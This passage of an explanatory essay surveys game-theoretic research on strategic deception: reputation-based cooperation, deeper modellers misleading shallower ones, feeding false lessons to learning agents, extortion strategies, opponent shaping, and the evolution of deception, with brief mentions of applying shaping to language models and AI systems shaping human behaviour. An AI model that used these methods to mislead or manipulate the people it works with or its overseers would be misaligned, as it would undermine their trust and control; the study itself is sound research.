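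If a selfish France defects after England has cooperated, it earns 1.5 and reveals that it isn't the tit-for-tat type. Both players then defect in every remaining round, so France earns nothing more. If France continues to pass for tit-for-tat with *n* rounds left, its total expected payoff is at least 0.1(*n* − 2) − 3.5, a bound derived by Kreps and colleagues. This exceeds 1.5 whenever *n* is greater than 52, so in a game of 1,000 rounds, a selfish France plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 948. If the chance of the tit-for-tat type were only 1 percent, it would do so until at most 502 rounds were left.

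The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. Some equilibria involve early defections, but for each of these, another equilibrium that both players like at least as well has defections only near the end. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so players may cooperate for longer than the bounds suggest.

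France may not be deceiving England here. As long as both types of France behave identically, England learns nothing from their behavior, so its estimate stays at 10 percent. But France could correct that estimate by defecting, and it gains by not doing so. If this is deception, it is unusual, because England gains too.

Cooperation may not even require England to doubt that France is selfish. Kreps and colleagues consider a case where England almost certainly knows that France is selfish, but France isn't sure that England knows. France plays tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling England. England pretends to be fooled, because it does better while the cooperation lasts. They then add another step, in which France knows that England knows, but England isn't sure that France knows this. France puts on an act it knows won't fool England, and England goes along in case France hasn't realised. Cooperating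 until near the end remains rational after any finite number of such steps, so modelling each other more deeply need not destroy the cooperation. It does break down if France's selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Some kinds of doubt can sustain cooperation only if both players are uncertain about each other. Suppose nobody is thought to be a tit-for-tat type, but a player might enjoy cooperating when the other cooperates too. If it is common knowledge that France is selfish, both players defect throughout, even if France is unsure about England. Making just one player transparent is therefore enough to end the cooperation. Even when the doubt is mutual, cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria.

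The doubt can also be about the number of rounds rather than the players. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible if that number is very slightly short of common knowledge. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, reports a laboratory test of the tit-for-tat model, which seemed to predict people's behaviour well.

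Players who don't reason backwards from the end may cooperate for a while without any such doubt. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, ran simulations in which more successful strategies became more common over time. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before it was exploited and died out. So cooperation may unravel quickly only if players both know each other's types and work out what that implies for every round.

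Whether better models help these players depends on what they reveal and on whether the game has a known end. If France really is the tit-for-tat type, it gains by proving it, because even a selfish England would then cooperate until the last round. If both players are selfish and the game has 1,000 rounds, they lose nearly everything they could have earned when that becomes common knowledge. If there is no known last round, selfish players can cooperate without the pretence. Defecting earns a player 0.5 now but can reduce their payoff by 1 in every later round. So when both can see every defection, the threat of losing the other's cooperation is enough to keep them cooperating at any discount factor above one third.

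## How the deeper thinker deceives the shallower one

Listeners can discount a lie only if they can imagine the speaker telling it. If France models England more deeply than England models France, England may have no hypothesis that fits what France is doing. England can then form false beliefs even if it updates perfectly on the evidence, and France can predict what those beliefs will be.

### Leading a belief astray

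*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 12 rounds of the earlier game, in which only France knows whether A or B is true. France scores 4 on left if A is true and 4 on middle if B is true. On right, it scores 2 if its row matches the truth (top for A, bottom for B) and loses 2 if not. The players see each other's moves but not the score.

The simplest France in these simulations has no model of England and treats England's three choices as equally likely. When A is true, its expected payoff is (4 + 0 + 2)/3 = 2 from top and (4 + 0 − 2)/3 ≈ 0.67 from bottom, so it plays top. An England of depth 0 knows how this France behaves. When it sees France play top, it concludes that A is true, plays middle and loses nothing.

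A France of depth 1 can simulate England's reasoning. For each row, it works out what England will conclude, what England will then play, and how much France will earn over the remaining rounds. When A is true, France opens by playing bottom. England concludes that B is true and plays left, so France earns 4. England's reasoning is sound, because every France it can model would play bottom mainly when B is true. On average, France's reward was 7 points higher than England's.

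An England of depth 2 expects the trick, so when it sees bottom, it concludes that A is true and plays right. France then loses 2 a round. France has no hypothesis for an England that reasons this deeply, so it still thinks it has fooled a depth-0 England and attributes England's strange choices to the small amount of randomness in every player's moves.

The same gap exists at every depth in this kind of model. An agent of depth *k* assumes that its opponent has depth *k* − 1, so it never considers an opponent of depth *k* + 1. It can't simply add that possibility, because a model of someone who fully models you would have to contain a model of you, which would have to contain that same model, and so on.

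Alon and colleagues also test a game in which the players' interests partly overlap. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Some simple senders make random offers. Others are selfish: they open near zero, raise their offers after a refusal, and lower them after an acceptance. A depth-0 receiver can tell them apart by the opening offer. It refuses a selfish sender's offers until they stop rising, but accepts anything from a random sender, because refusing wouldn't change the next offer.

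A depth-1 sender pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer that a selfish sender would rarely make. For illustration, suppose a selfish sender makes this offer 1 time in 100 and a random sender makes it 1 time in 11, and the receiver starts out thinking that a third of senders are random. After the offer, it puts the chance that this one is random at

(1/3 × 1/11) / (1/3 × 1/11 + 2/3 × 1/100) ≈ 0.82

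The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make low offers as high ones, so low offers never rule out a random sender. In the simulations, the receiver believed for all 12 rounds that the sender was probably random, while the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected. The deception works only because the receiver thinks some senders really are random. If there were other types to imitate, a deceiver would need to pick one that the receiver treats better than the deceiver's own type.

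Alon and colleagues include greater depth in their definition of deception, so these simulations can't show that deception requires it. France's false promises could deceive even an England that knew France's strategy, but England's beliefs were still right on average. If France reasons more deeply than England, it can also make those beliefs wrong on average.

### The feint at Calais

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) starts with the Allies' feint at Calais and landing in Normandy in 1944. Lies between enemies are hard to explain with standard game theory because it assumes that each side has correct expectations about the other (Crawford 2001, slides on the same work). Crawford therefore lets some players be less than fully rational and has the rational ones take this into account.

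*Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, a set of lecture slides, has a table of deliberately exaggerated payoffs for the invasion, showing what the Allies gain and the Germans lose. Calais is the more valuable target because it is closer to the English coast.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

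If both sides are fully rational, the Germans defend Calais 60 percent of the time, which leaves the Allies with an average payoff of 0.2 wherever they attack. Nothing the Allies say changes this. But if half of German commanders believe whatever they hear, and the Allies don't know which kind they face, the Allies can do better by leaking a plan to attack Normandy and then attacking Calais. A credulous commander defends Normandy and loses 2. A rational one expects the trick, defends Calais and gains 1, so the Allies average 0.5. Crawford finds the same pattern in some of the model's main cases, where rational players exploit less rational ones but aren't fooled themselves.

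If enough commanders are rational, they can protect the credulous ones. When 30 percent are credulous, the other 70 percent can respond to the leak by defending Calais six times in seven, so the Allies still meet a defended Calais 60 percent of the time. The Allies' payoff is then back to 0.2, and they gain nothing by lying. With these payoffs, lying helps the Allies only when more than 40 percent of commanders are credulous.

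In 1944 the Allies actually feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy. One possible explanation for the feint's success is that the Germans were unsure what kind of enemy they faced. A straightforward attacker might prepare openly to land at Calais, while a cunning one would imitate those preparations and land in Normandy. Leaving Calais open is the worse mistake, so a rational commander should defend it as long as the chance of an attack there is at least 40 percent. If half of the attackers who seem to be heading for Calais are cunning, a commander who knows this will still defend Calais, and every cunning attacker will succeed. Thinking more deeply about strategy wouldn't help the commander, but better evidence about this particular attacker would.

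### How much depth is worth

In these examples, one extra step of modelling can determine who wins. Simulations of competition between agents with different modelling depths suggest that the first two steps help a lot and later ones much less.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent of order 0 looks only at what its opponent has played. If the opponent has favoured rock, it plays paper. An agent of order 1 imagines its opponent reasoning this way, so if it has favoured rock itself, it expects paper and plays scissors. An agent of order 2 imagines an opponent of order 1. If that opponent has favoured rock, the agent expects it to predict paper and play scissors, so the agent plays rock.

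In *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij measured the benefit of each additional order by matching each agent against one that was one order lower. Each match lasted 20 games, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and they averaged the scores over 1,000 matches for each pair of learning speeds. The agents didn't know each other's order. They all started by playing at order 0 and trusted a higher order only when it produced correct predictions that the lower orders had not produced.

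At the best learning speeds, an order-1 agent averaged about 0.9 points a game against an order-0 agent, and order 2 did about as well against order 1. But order 3 never averaged as much as 0.3 points against order 2, and the faster learner won when order 4 played order 3. De Weerd and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in Limited Bidding, a game where players secretly choose which of their five tokens to spend each round.

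A version with five moves gave much the same results, so having only three moves doesn't by itself explain the decline. Whether each move had a single best reply did matter. When two different moves beat each move, order 1's best score against order 0 fell from 0.9 to 0.3, because an opponent with two equally good options is hard to predict even if you know its reasoning exactly.

None of these agents lies, so the simulations measure only how well one agent can predict another. In these simulations, the weaker player can also break even on average against any opponent, however deep, by picking moves at random. This requires no modelling, but the player gives up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

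*CABO*, Udrea's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, comes closer to deception. In the card game CABO, players hold mostly unseen cards and try to end the round with the lowest total. Some cards let them look at or swap others. An order-2 agent might take a high card that allows a swap, even though this worsens its hand, because an order-1 opponent will expect it to use the swap and may delay ending the round. Each agent considers 1,000 possible arrangements of the hidden cards before it moves, and always assumes that its opponent is one order shallower.

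Udrea concludes that deeper agents have an advantage in pairs, and that this advantage shrinks or reverses when four play together. The evidence for both claims is thin. Across 1,000 games per pairing, orders 1 to 3 each won about 5 percentage points more games than order 0, but differences of that size could easily be chance. Order 3 beat order 2 by 51.7 percent to 43.7, with the rest tied, which was the only significant result among the six pairings. If depth made no difference, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 6 percent. Order 3 won slightly less often than order 1 when the two played each other.

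With four players, the order-0 agent won 25.9 percent of games, order 1 won 23.4, order 2 won 22.3 and order 3 won 24.9. Differences that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so these results show no clear advantage or reversal. Udrea's explanation is still plausible. At a table with one agent of each order, an agent that assumes everyone is one step shallower is wrong about most of its opponents. The same mistake might explain order 3's poor result against order 1, which doesn't bluff the way order 3 expects. Udrea suggests testing this by putting one order-3 agent at a table with three order-2 agents, where its assumption would be correct.

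Biologists have proposed that this kind of competition helped to produce intelligence, because modelling others gives an animal an advantage over its rivals (the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis). Byrne and Corp (2004) found that primate species with a larger neocortex have higher recorded rates of deception. McNally and Jackson (2013) argued that cooperation itself favours deception, because when animals help only cooperators, cheats have a reason to hide their cheating. They also found more deception in primate species that cooperate more.

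These are comparisons between species, so they can't show which came first. Also, a trick an animal learned by trial and error may look just like one that relies on a model of its victim. Udrea also cites modelling work by Devaine and colleagues, which suggests that general cognitive capacity, rather than social complexity, may be the main reason some primates model others more deeply.

In Ștefan Sarkadi's Evolutionary Deception Game, a simulation of competing agents, deception drives the evolution of deeper modelling. If victims respond to deception by thinking harder, deceivers have a reason to do the same. Alon and colleagues cite Sarkadi's work when they warn that this could become a burdensome arms race, and Heller and Mohlin's evolutionary model explicitly includes that burden.

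### Noticing that something is wrong

Alon and colleagues describe a defence that a shallow agent can use without understanding how an opponent is deceiving it. The agent only has to notice that nobody it can imagine would behave as the opponent does. They compare this to an ant colony facing a parasite that looks like an ant. The parasite may get past the guards, but the guards could still notice that it eats and never works.

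After every round, the agent runs two tests on each type of opponent it can imagine. The first checks whether the opponent's behaviour is typical of that type. In the ultimatum game, the agent simulates 200 sequences of offers that the type might have made and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than most of the simulated ones, the type fails the test.

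In the second test, the agent simulates how much reward it would have earned so far against this type, and the type fails if the agent's actual total is unusually high or low. At a setting of 0.1, the actual total must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals, and at 0.3, between the 30th and 70th. A similar setting controls how strict the first test is.

Once a type fails either test, the agent rules it out for good. When no types are left, the agent stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, so both it and the sender lose their shares. In a zero-sum game, it picks the move with the best worst-case outcome.

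The reward test can limit how little a sender who poses as random offers. Twelve truly random offers total about 6 on average. By a rough calculation, the receiver tolerates a total as low as about 4.6 at a setting of 0.1, and about 5.4 at 0.3. A sender who wants the game to last all 12 rounds therefore can't offer 0.1 each time, because that would total only 1.2.

Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows how the tests work and can predict when it will fail them. In their simulations, the sender still posed as a random one, but it varied its offers more and paid out more. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. The defence reduced the gain from deception, but the receiver still didn't learn what kind of sender it faced.

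How much the defence helps the receiver depends on how greedy the sender is. Without it, the receiver earns about 0.1 a round. Against a sender willing to keep as little as a tenth of the money, the receiver earned more than this under most settings of the defence, and twice as much under the best. A sender who insisted on keeping at least half soon triggered the refusals, and the receiver usually ended up with less than 0.1. The sender also lost a great deal, and the threat of that loss is meant to deter it. But the threat works only if the sender believes it, and these receivers carry it out automatically.

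In the game with A and B, Alon and colleagues give the defence to the depth-1 France that a depth-2 England is outwitting. France can't test its rewards because the score is hidden, but it notices that England's moves don't match any England it can imagine. When A is true, top can't earn France less than 0 and bottom might lose it 2, so it switches to top. This is also what the simplest, honest France would have played. England's best reply is middle, and both then earn 0. France has protected itself by giving up its own deception. It could do better by leaking a little information, which would earn it at least 1 a round on average, but finding that strategy requires working out the whole game.

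The tests can also miss a deceiver that imitates an honest partner closely enough, and Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a last-moment betrayal would need separate precautions. A victim could try to learn a deeper model instead, but a clever opponent may be able to manipulate what it learns.

### What suspicion costs

The receiver's tests often wrongly fail random senders. At a setting of 0.1, a random sender's total falls outside the accepted range in about one round in five, because the range leaves out the top and bottom tenths. At 0.3, this happens in about three rounds in five. A single failure is permanent, so the risk of a false alarm grows as the game goes on. In the simulations, the false-alarm rate over the game stayed below one half with the loosest settings and came close to 1 with strict ones.

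Even the defence's loosest settings cut the receiver's average earnings against a random sender from 0.5 a round to about 0.4. The defence gained the receiver at most about 0.1 against the less greedy deceiver. On these figures, it is worth having only if deceivers are at least as common as random senders, or if the threat of it keeps deceivers away altogether. No single setting was best against random senders and both kinds of deceiver.

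A partner who is more generous than expected can also trigger the defence wrongly, because the reward test rejects totals that are too high as well as too low. An honest mistake or an opponent simpler than the agent assumes may also trigger it. Alon and colleagues suggest making the defence less strict by having the agent estimate how well each type fits, rather than accepting or rejecting each type outright.

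Modelling others more deeply can also cause unjustified suspicion. Suppose a receiver has depth 2 and assumes that every sender has depth 1. It knows that such senders pose as random, so it mistakes a sender who really is random for one in disguise. Alon and colleagues mention earlier work that explains paranoia in people in roughly this way, as the result of modelling others too deeply. They offer their own mechanism as an alternative, in which a person who doesn't think especially deeply about others can still become paranoid if the alarm is too sensitive.

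## How an agent that learns about others can be fed false lessons

An agent with a poor model of its opponent can improve that model by watching the opponent. But an opponent that knows this has a reason to behave misleadingly. Strategic teaching means choosing actions partly to influence what another agent learns from them. The lesson can be honest, as when France punishes a broken promise so that England will keep the next one. Teaching becomes strategic deception when the lesson is false and the teacher benefits from it.

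Any agent that keeps adjusting to what it sees faces what Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the "get taught and exploited" problem. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* describes a program for games like poker that builds a model of its opponent from how often the opponent takes each action and plays the best reply, updating both as it goes. An opponent who understood such a program could fold too often in small pots until the program learned to bluff constantly, then call its bluff in a large pot.

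### A false lesson the learner never tests

Suppose England moves first and picks up or down. France sees this and picks left or right. Theorists call this a Stackelberg game, where the first mover is the leader and the second is the follower. England's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | France plays left | France plays right |
|---|---|---|
| England plays up | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| England plays down | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

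England doesn't know France's payoffs, so it tries both moves and watches what happens. An honest France answers up with left and down with right. England learns that up earns it 3 and down earns it 2, so it settles on up, and France gets 1 a round.

France wants England to play down. So whenever England tries up during the learning period, France plays right, even though this earns France 0 instead of 1. England concludes that France always prefers right and settles on down, which earns each of them 2.

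From then on, France doesn't have to pretend. Right is its best response to down, so everything England sees fits France's true preferences. England's false belief is about what France would do after up, which England no longer plays. If England judges its model by how well it predicts France's moves, the model looks perfect.

Compared with honest play, France gets 1 less in each round that England plays up and 1 more in each round that England plays down. Deception therefore leaves France better off if England plays down in more than half of all rounds. England could reduce France's gain by occasionally going back to up as a test, but each test lowers England's payoff by 2, and a patient France will keep playing right.

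### How much the learner can lose

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) studied a follower that can imitate any preferences it likes. If the leader trusts what it learns, the follower can steer it to any outcome, as long as the leader gets at least its maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. Finding the right preferences to imitate takes little computation.

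The follower's basic trick is to respond in a way that hurts the leader whenever the leader tries something the follower doesn't want. The hard part of the proof is finding fake payoffs that would make these responses look sincere. In the example, England can guarantee itself an average of 1.5 by playing up a quarter of the time, whether France plays left or right. England gets 2 when it plays down and France plays right, which is more than its guarantee, so France can steer it there. England then gets 1 less than it would against an honest France.

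In security games, learning may not help the defender at all. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, study a defender who divides guards among several targets and an attacker who observes how often each one is protected. The defender tries to learn which targets the attacker values by varying her patrols and seeing where it strikes.

In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if the target is guarded. Against an honest attacker, the defender guards A three-quarters of the time. The attacker then averages 0.75 at either target, and the defender loses 0.25 on average. If the attacker behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender splits the guard's time equally between the targets.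 The attacker then attacks A and averages 1.5, and the defender's average loss doubles to 0.5.

An equal split is the defender's maximin strategy, the one she would choose if she knew nothing about the attacker and planned for the worst. Gan and colleagues prove that attackers in these games can always do as well as possible by misleading the defender into playing that strategy. They don't count what the attacker loses while misleading her, so the result applies best when the learning period is short compared with what follows.

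A leader can also mislead a follower. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) considers followers that favour whichever action has brought the highest rewards so far, with a bonus for actions they have rarely tried. The leader first rewards one action, then switches to a strategy that exploits followers that still choose it. The paper identifies a class of games where this leaves the leader better off than the best honest commitment would, but doesn't claim the same for every game. Unlike with France's lesson, the follower sees contrary evidence as soon as the leader switches, so it should eventually unlearn this one.

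### Deciding in advance how to use what you learn

Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender commit to a policy, a rule for how she will act on what she learns. Suppose she announces that whenever an equal split looks best, she will guard B only 49 percent of the time. An attacker that really valued both targets at 1 would then attack B. An attacker pretending to have those values must also attack B to keep up the pretense, and it averages about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. It could attack A instead, but the defender would then know it had lied. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker never does this.

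England can protect itself in a similar way. Suppose it thinks France is either the ordinary type in the table or a stubborn type that always prefers right. England announces that if France always seems to prefer right, England will play up slightly more than half the time. An ordinary France would then earn slightly less than 1 by pretending to be stubborn, so it has no reason to pretend, and England gets 3. But if France really is stubborn, England earns only about 1, instead of the 2 it could get by playing down. The policy is worth having if England thinks France is more likely to be ordinary than stubborn. England also has to stick to it, even when it is convinced that France is stubborn and that playing down would earn more.

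Finding the best policy can be much harder than finding the best response to an honest follower. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove that, for a leader who knows how likely each type of follower is, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes manageable if the leader can randomise between outcomes and considers only policies that make honesty the follower's best choice. Birmpas and colleagues expect the best policy to be very hard to compute when the follower can imitate any payoffs, and they leave the problem open.

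Simulations in the same paper by Gan, Xu and colleagues suggest that deception typically does less harm than in these examples. In randomly generated games, a leader who naively trusted a deceptive follower usually earned almost as much as one who faced an honest follower. The losses grew when the follower had more possible types to imitate, and were clearer in games designed to make deception more harmful.

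One reason for the small losses is that false lessons can help the learner. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma lose 1 each if they both cooperate and 2 each if they both defect, and the learner, as leader, moves first. A follower known to be selfish will defect whatever the leader does, so the leader defects too. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader cooperates. As long as the follower maintains the pretense by cooperating too, each loses 1 instead of 2.

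### Exploitation without a false belief

A learner can also lose out without believing anything false. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe strategies that let one player extort the other. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 a round and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets 0. An extorter with a factor of 3 can force the average scores to satisfy

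extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (victim's score − 1)

whatever the victim does. One way is to choose each move at random, with odds that depend on the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the victim always cooperates, the extorter defects in 4 rounds out of 11 in the long run. The extorter averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 ≈ 3.73, and the victim averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 ≈ 1.91. If the victim always defects, both average 1. The victim can raise its score above 1 only by raising the extorter's three times as far above 1, so a victim that simply learns to improve its own score will learn to cooperate every time.

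An extorter's victim might know the extorter's exact strategy and still do best by cooperating. Extortion of this kind isn't strategic deception, because the extorter doesn't need the victim to believe anything false. If the extorter never changes its strategy, a better model of its moves won't help the victim.

According to Press and Dyson, only a player with a theory of mind can do better. Such a player can reason that the extorter also wants a high score, and refuse to cooperate until the extorter offers a fairer split. Refusing lowers the victim's score by about 0.91 a round and the extorter's by about 2.73, so an extorter that can adapt has a strong reason to give in. The game becomes a negotiation in which each side can threaten to leave both with low scores.

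Extortion also does badly when it spreads. When two extorters of this kind meet, both their equations can hold only if each scores 1, the same as in mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that such strategies are therefore unstable in an evolving population. Extorters might avoid the problem by recognising each other, but according to the paper this advantage would be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

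### When both sides model each other's learning

The best reply to the argument from false lessons is that a learner can model the effect it has on its opponent's learning too. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an algorithm called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy *x* to raise its payoff *V*(*x*, *y*), treating the opponent's strategy *y* as fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise

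*V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*)

where Δ*y* is the change it expects the opponent to make in its next learning step. That change depends on *x*, so the learner can choose *x* partly to influence it. For example, if it rewards cooperation and punishes defection, an opponent that wants a higher payoff will learn to cooperate more. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

Two ordinary learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tend to end up defecting, whereas two LOLA learners could learn to cooperate. But LOLA has to assume how its opponent learns, and it treats the opponent as an ordinary learner even when the opponent also uses LOLA. Agents who assume that everyone else reasons one step less deeply than they do make a similar mistake.

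*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) describes a way to train an agent without hard-coding the opponent's learning rule. The agent plays a long series of games against opponents that update their strategies between games, and it can see the whole series. When it updates its own strategy, it credits each action with rewards from later games as well as the current one, so it can discover that an action increased its rewards by changing what the opponent learned. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in several standard social dilemmas, including one that required them to coordinate over many steps.

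They also explain why the agents cooperate. A learning-aware agent does best against an ordinary learner by extorting it. When two learning-aware agents meet, each tries to push the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating more. Training therefore needs both kinds of opponent. Ordinary learners give the agents a reason to stop constantly defecting, and other learning-aware agents then make one-sided extortion hard to sustain.

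Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can discover all this without special machinery for modelling learning. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 1 a round if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the other player lost 1. An agent faced another learning agent in half the games and a simple program in the rest. The program had randomly chosen odds of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent they faced.

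The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both of the training methods that Weis and colleagues tried. They ended up defecting when the experimenters removed the simple programs, and also when the experimenters told them at the start whether they faced another learner or a simple program and, if it was a program, its exact odds. An agent that already has this information doesn't need to learn from its opponent's moves, so its opponent has less opportunity to shape what it does. More accurate information about the opponent therefore removed the cooperation, much as common knowledge of selfishness does in a game with a known end.

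Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to adapt to each one within a single game. They then froze it, so that it could still adapt during a game but no longer improve between games, and trained a new agent against it, which learned to extort it. The extorter earned about 0.9 a round with one training method, which was more than its victim earned but slightly less than each would have earned if both had always cooperated. It earned about 1.25 with the other method. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

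With the second training method, some pairs of extorters started to cooperate but later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Even in the mixed training that led to cooperation, agents defected heavily against simple programs that didn't retaliate tit-for-tat. They had learned to cooperate with opponents that could punish defection and to exploit those that couldn't.

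These experiments test whether an agent can gain by steering another's learning, and the answer depends heavily on whether the other agent can do the same. They don't test whether shaping would stop France from faking its preferences, because none of these agents sends messages or hides its payoffs. In 2025, Segura and colleagues and Piche and colleagues applied opponent shaping to language models, which also adapt to what they see during a conversation.

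If only one side can shape the other, the shaped side may still gain. Meulemans and colleagues note that adding a learning-aware agent to a group of ordinary learners has often left everyone better off by breaking the habit of mutual defection. Even Press and Dyson's victim earns 1.91 instead of 1. But the more capable agent decides how to divide the gain. *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same mechanism to cooperation between equals, one-sided influence over less sophisticated opponents, and AI systems that shape human behaviour.

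## When insight is mutual, and what deceiving costs

Shallow targets are easier to deceive than well-informed ones, so it matters a lot how much effort it takes to become either. On the third view, better modelling can make deception more or less effective, depending on who can model whom and how much effort that takes them.

### Honesty that shows

Honesty can benefit people if others can recognize it. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is rational to become someone who cooperates with other cooperators, provided people can judge each other's dispositions better than chance. The economist Robert Frank made a similar case for having a conscience in 1987, arguing that someone who would feel too guilty to cheat is an attractive partner, but only if others can tell.

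In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the extortion example, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose half the population always defects, and the other half cooperates only with those who seem to be cooperators. Two cooperators recognise each other 80 percent of the time, and a cooperator mistakes a defector for a cooperator 20 percent of the time. Cooperators then average 1.7 and defectors 1.4.

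One objection is that defectors will learn to copy the signs. If cooperators mistake defectors for cooperators 40 percent of the time, cooperators average 1.6 and defectors 1.8. The economist Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001, and he and Arthur Robson later sharpened it. Tightened lips may reveal what someone feels, but evolution produced that signal and could also produce convincing fakes. A full account would have to explain why convincing fakes haven't evolved.

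### The price of a successful deception

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) model preferences that evolve together with the ability to hide and detect them. Each agent's type consists of its preferences and its cognitive level. Agents meet in random pairs to play a game. Level 1 deducts nothing from an agent's payoff, and each higher level deducts more than the one below. Types with higher net payoffs become more common. An agent's preferences can differ from its payoffs, so it might like cooperating even when defecting would earn it more.

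When agents of different levels meet, the higher one has some chance of deceiving the lower one. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then picks its best response to that false belief. If the deception fails, or if the agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium based on them.

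A population is stable if no small group of newcomers can do better than the residents. Heller and Mohlin show that, in almost all games, everyone in a stable population must play the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total payoff. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, that is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6.

The proof relies on the "secret handshake", which Robson introduced in 1990. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1. Newcomers arrive with the same cognitive level as the most sophisticated residents, so nobody can deceive them. They defect against residents but recognise and cooperate with each other. If they make up 1 percent of the population, they average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 before subtracting the cost of their cognitive level, which the most sophisticated residents also bear. The residents can't punish the newcomers for cooperating with each other, because the newcomers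 treat residents exactly as other residents do. The same strategy works against any population whose most sophisticated members play inefficiently among themselves.

Once everyone cooperates, a higher level earns nothing extra, so agents in a stable population all stay at level 1. They cooperate with each other and defect against anyone whose preferences show that it won't cooperate. An undisguised defector therefore gains nothing, but one with a higher level can sometimes pass for a cooperator. Cooperation survives only if

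deviation gain ≤ smallest value of (cost of a level ÷ its chance of deceiving level 1)

The right-hand side is a deceiver's average loss per successful deception. Here the deviation gain is 5 − 3 = 2. The table shows the results for a deceiver that cooperates whenever its deception fails.

| Cost of the higher level | Chance of deceiving level 1 | Cost per success | Deceiver's average payoff, after costs | Is cooperation stable? |
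|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 percent | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 40 percent | 1.25 | 3.3 | No |
| 0.25 | 20 percent | 1.25 | 3.15 | No |

Cooperators earn 3. Deceivers are no better at deceiving in the last row than in the first, but cooperation still fails because reasoning at the higher level takes less effort. So if better modelling lets everyone think more deeply with less effort, it can undermine honesty even when targets keep pace with deceivers. If it helps level-1 agents see through deceivers without extra effort, it supports honesty.

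Cooperation is unstable if even one level of deception has too low a ratio of cost to success rate. Suppose level 2 has a ratio of 2.5, but level 3 costs 0.9 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Level 3 then has a ratio of 1.5, which is too low for cooperation to be stable. When the condition fails, this game has no stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods when agents of different levels coexist and play inefficiently.

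In the first row of the table, nobody deceives anyone in settled play, yet an agent who tried would succeed one time in five. Deception can therefore disappear without becoming especially hard to pull off, as long as agents would lose more by deceiving than they would gain.

### Arms races with nothing to win

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, offer no gain from cooperating because one player's win is the other's loss. Heller and Mohlin find that agents of different levels can coexist in a stable population in such games. They assume that a higher-level agent always deceives a lower-level one. The higher-level agent tricks its opponent into playing rock and then plays paper. Agents of the same level choose at random and break even on average.

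Suppose a win adds 1 point, a loss subtracts 1, and each level above the first subtracts another 0.6. The population can then settle as follows.

| Level | Share of population | Average winnings | Cost of level | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 percent | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 20 percent | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
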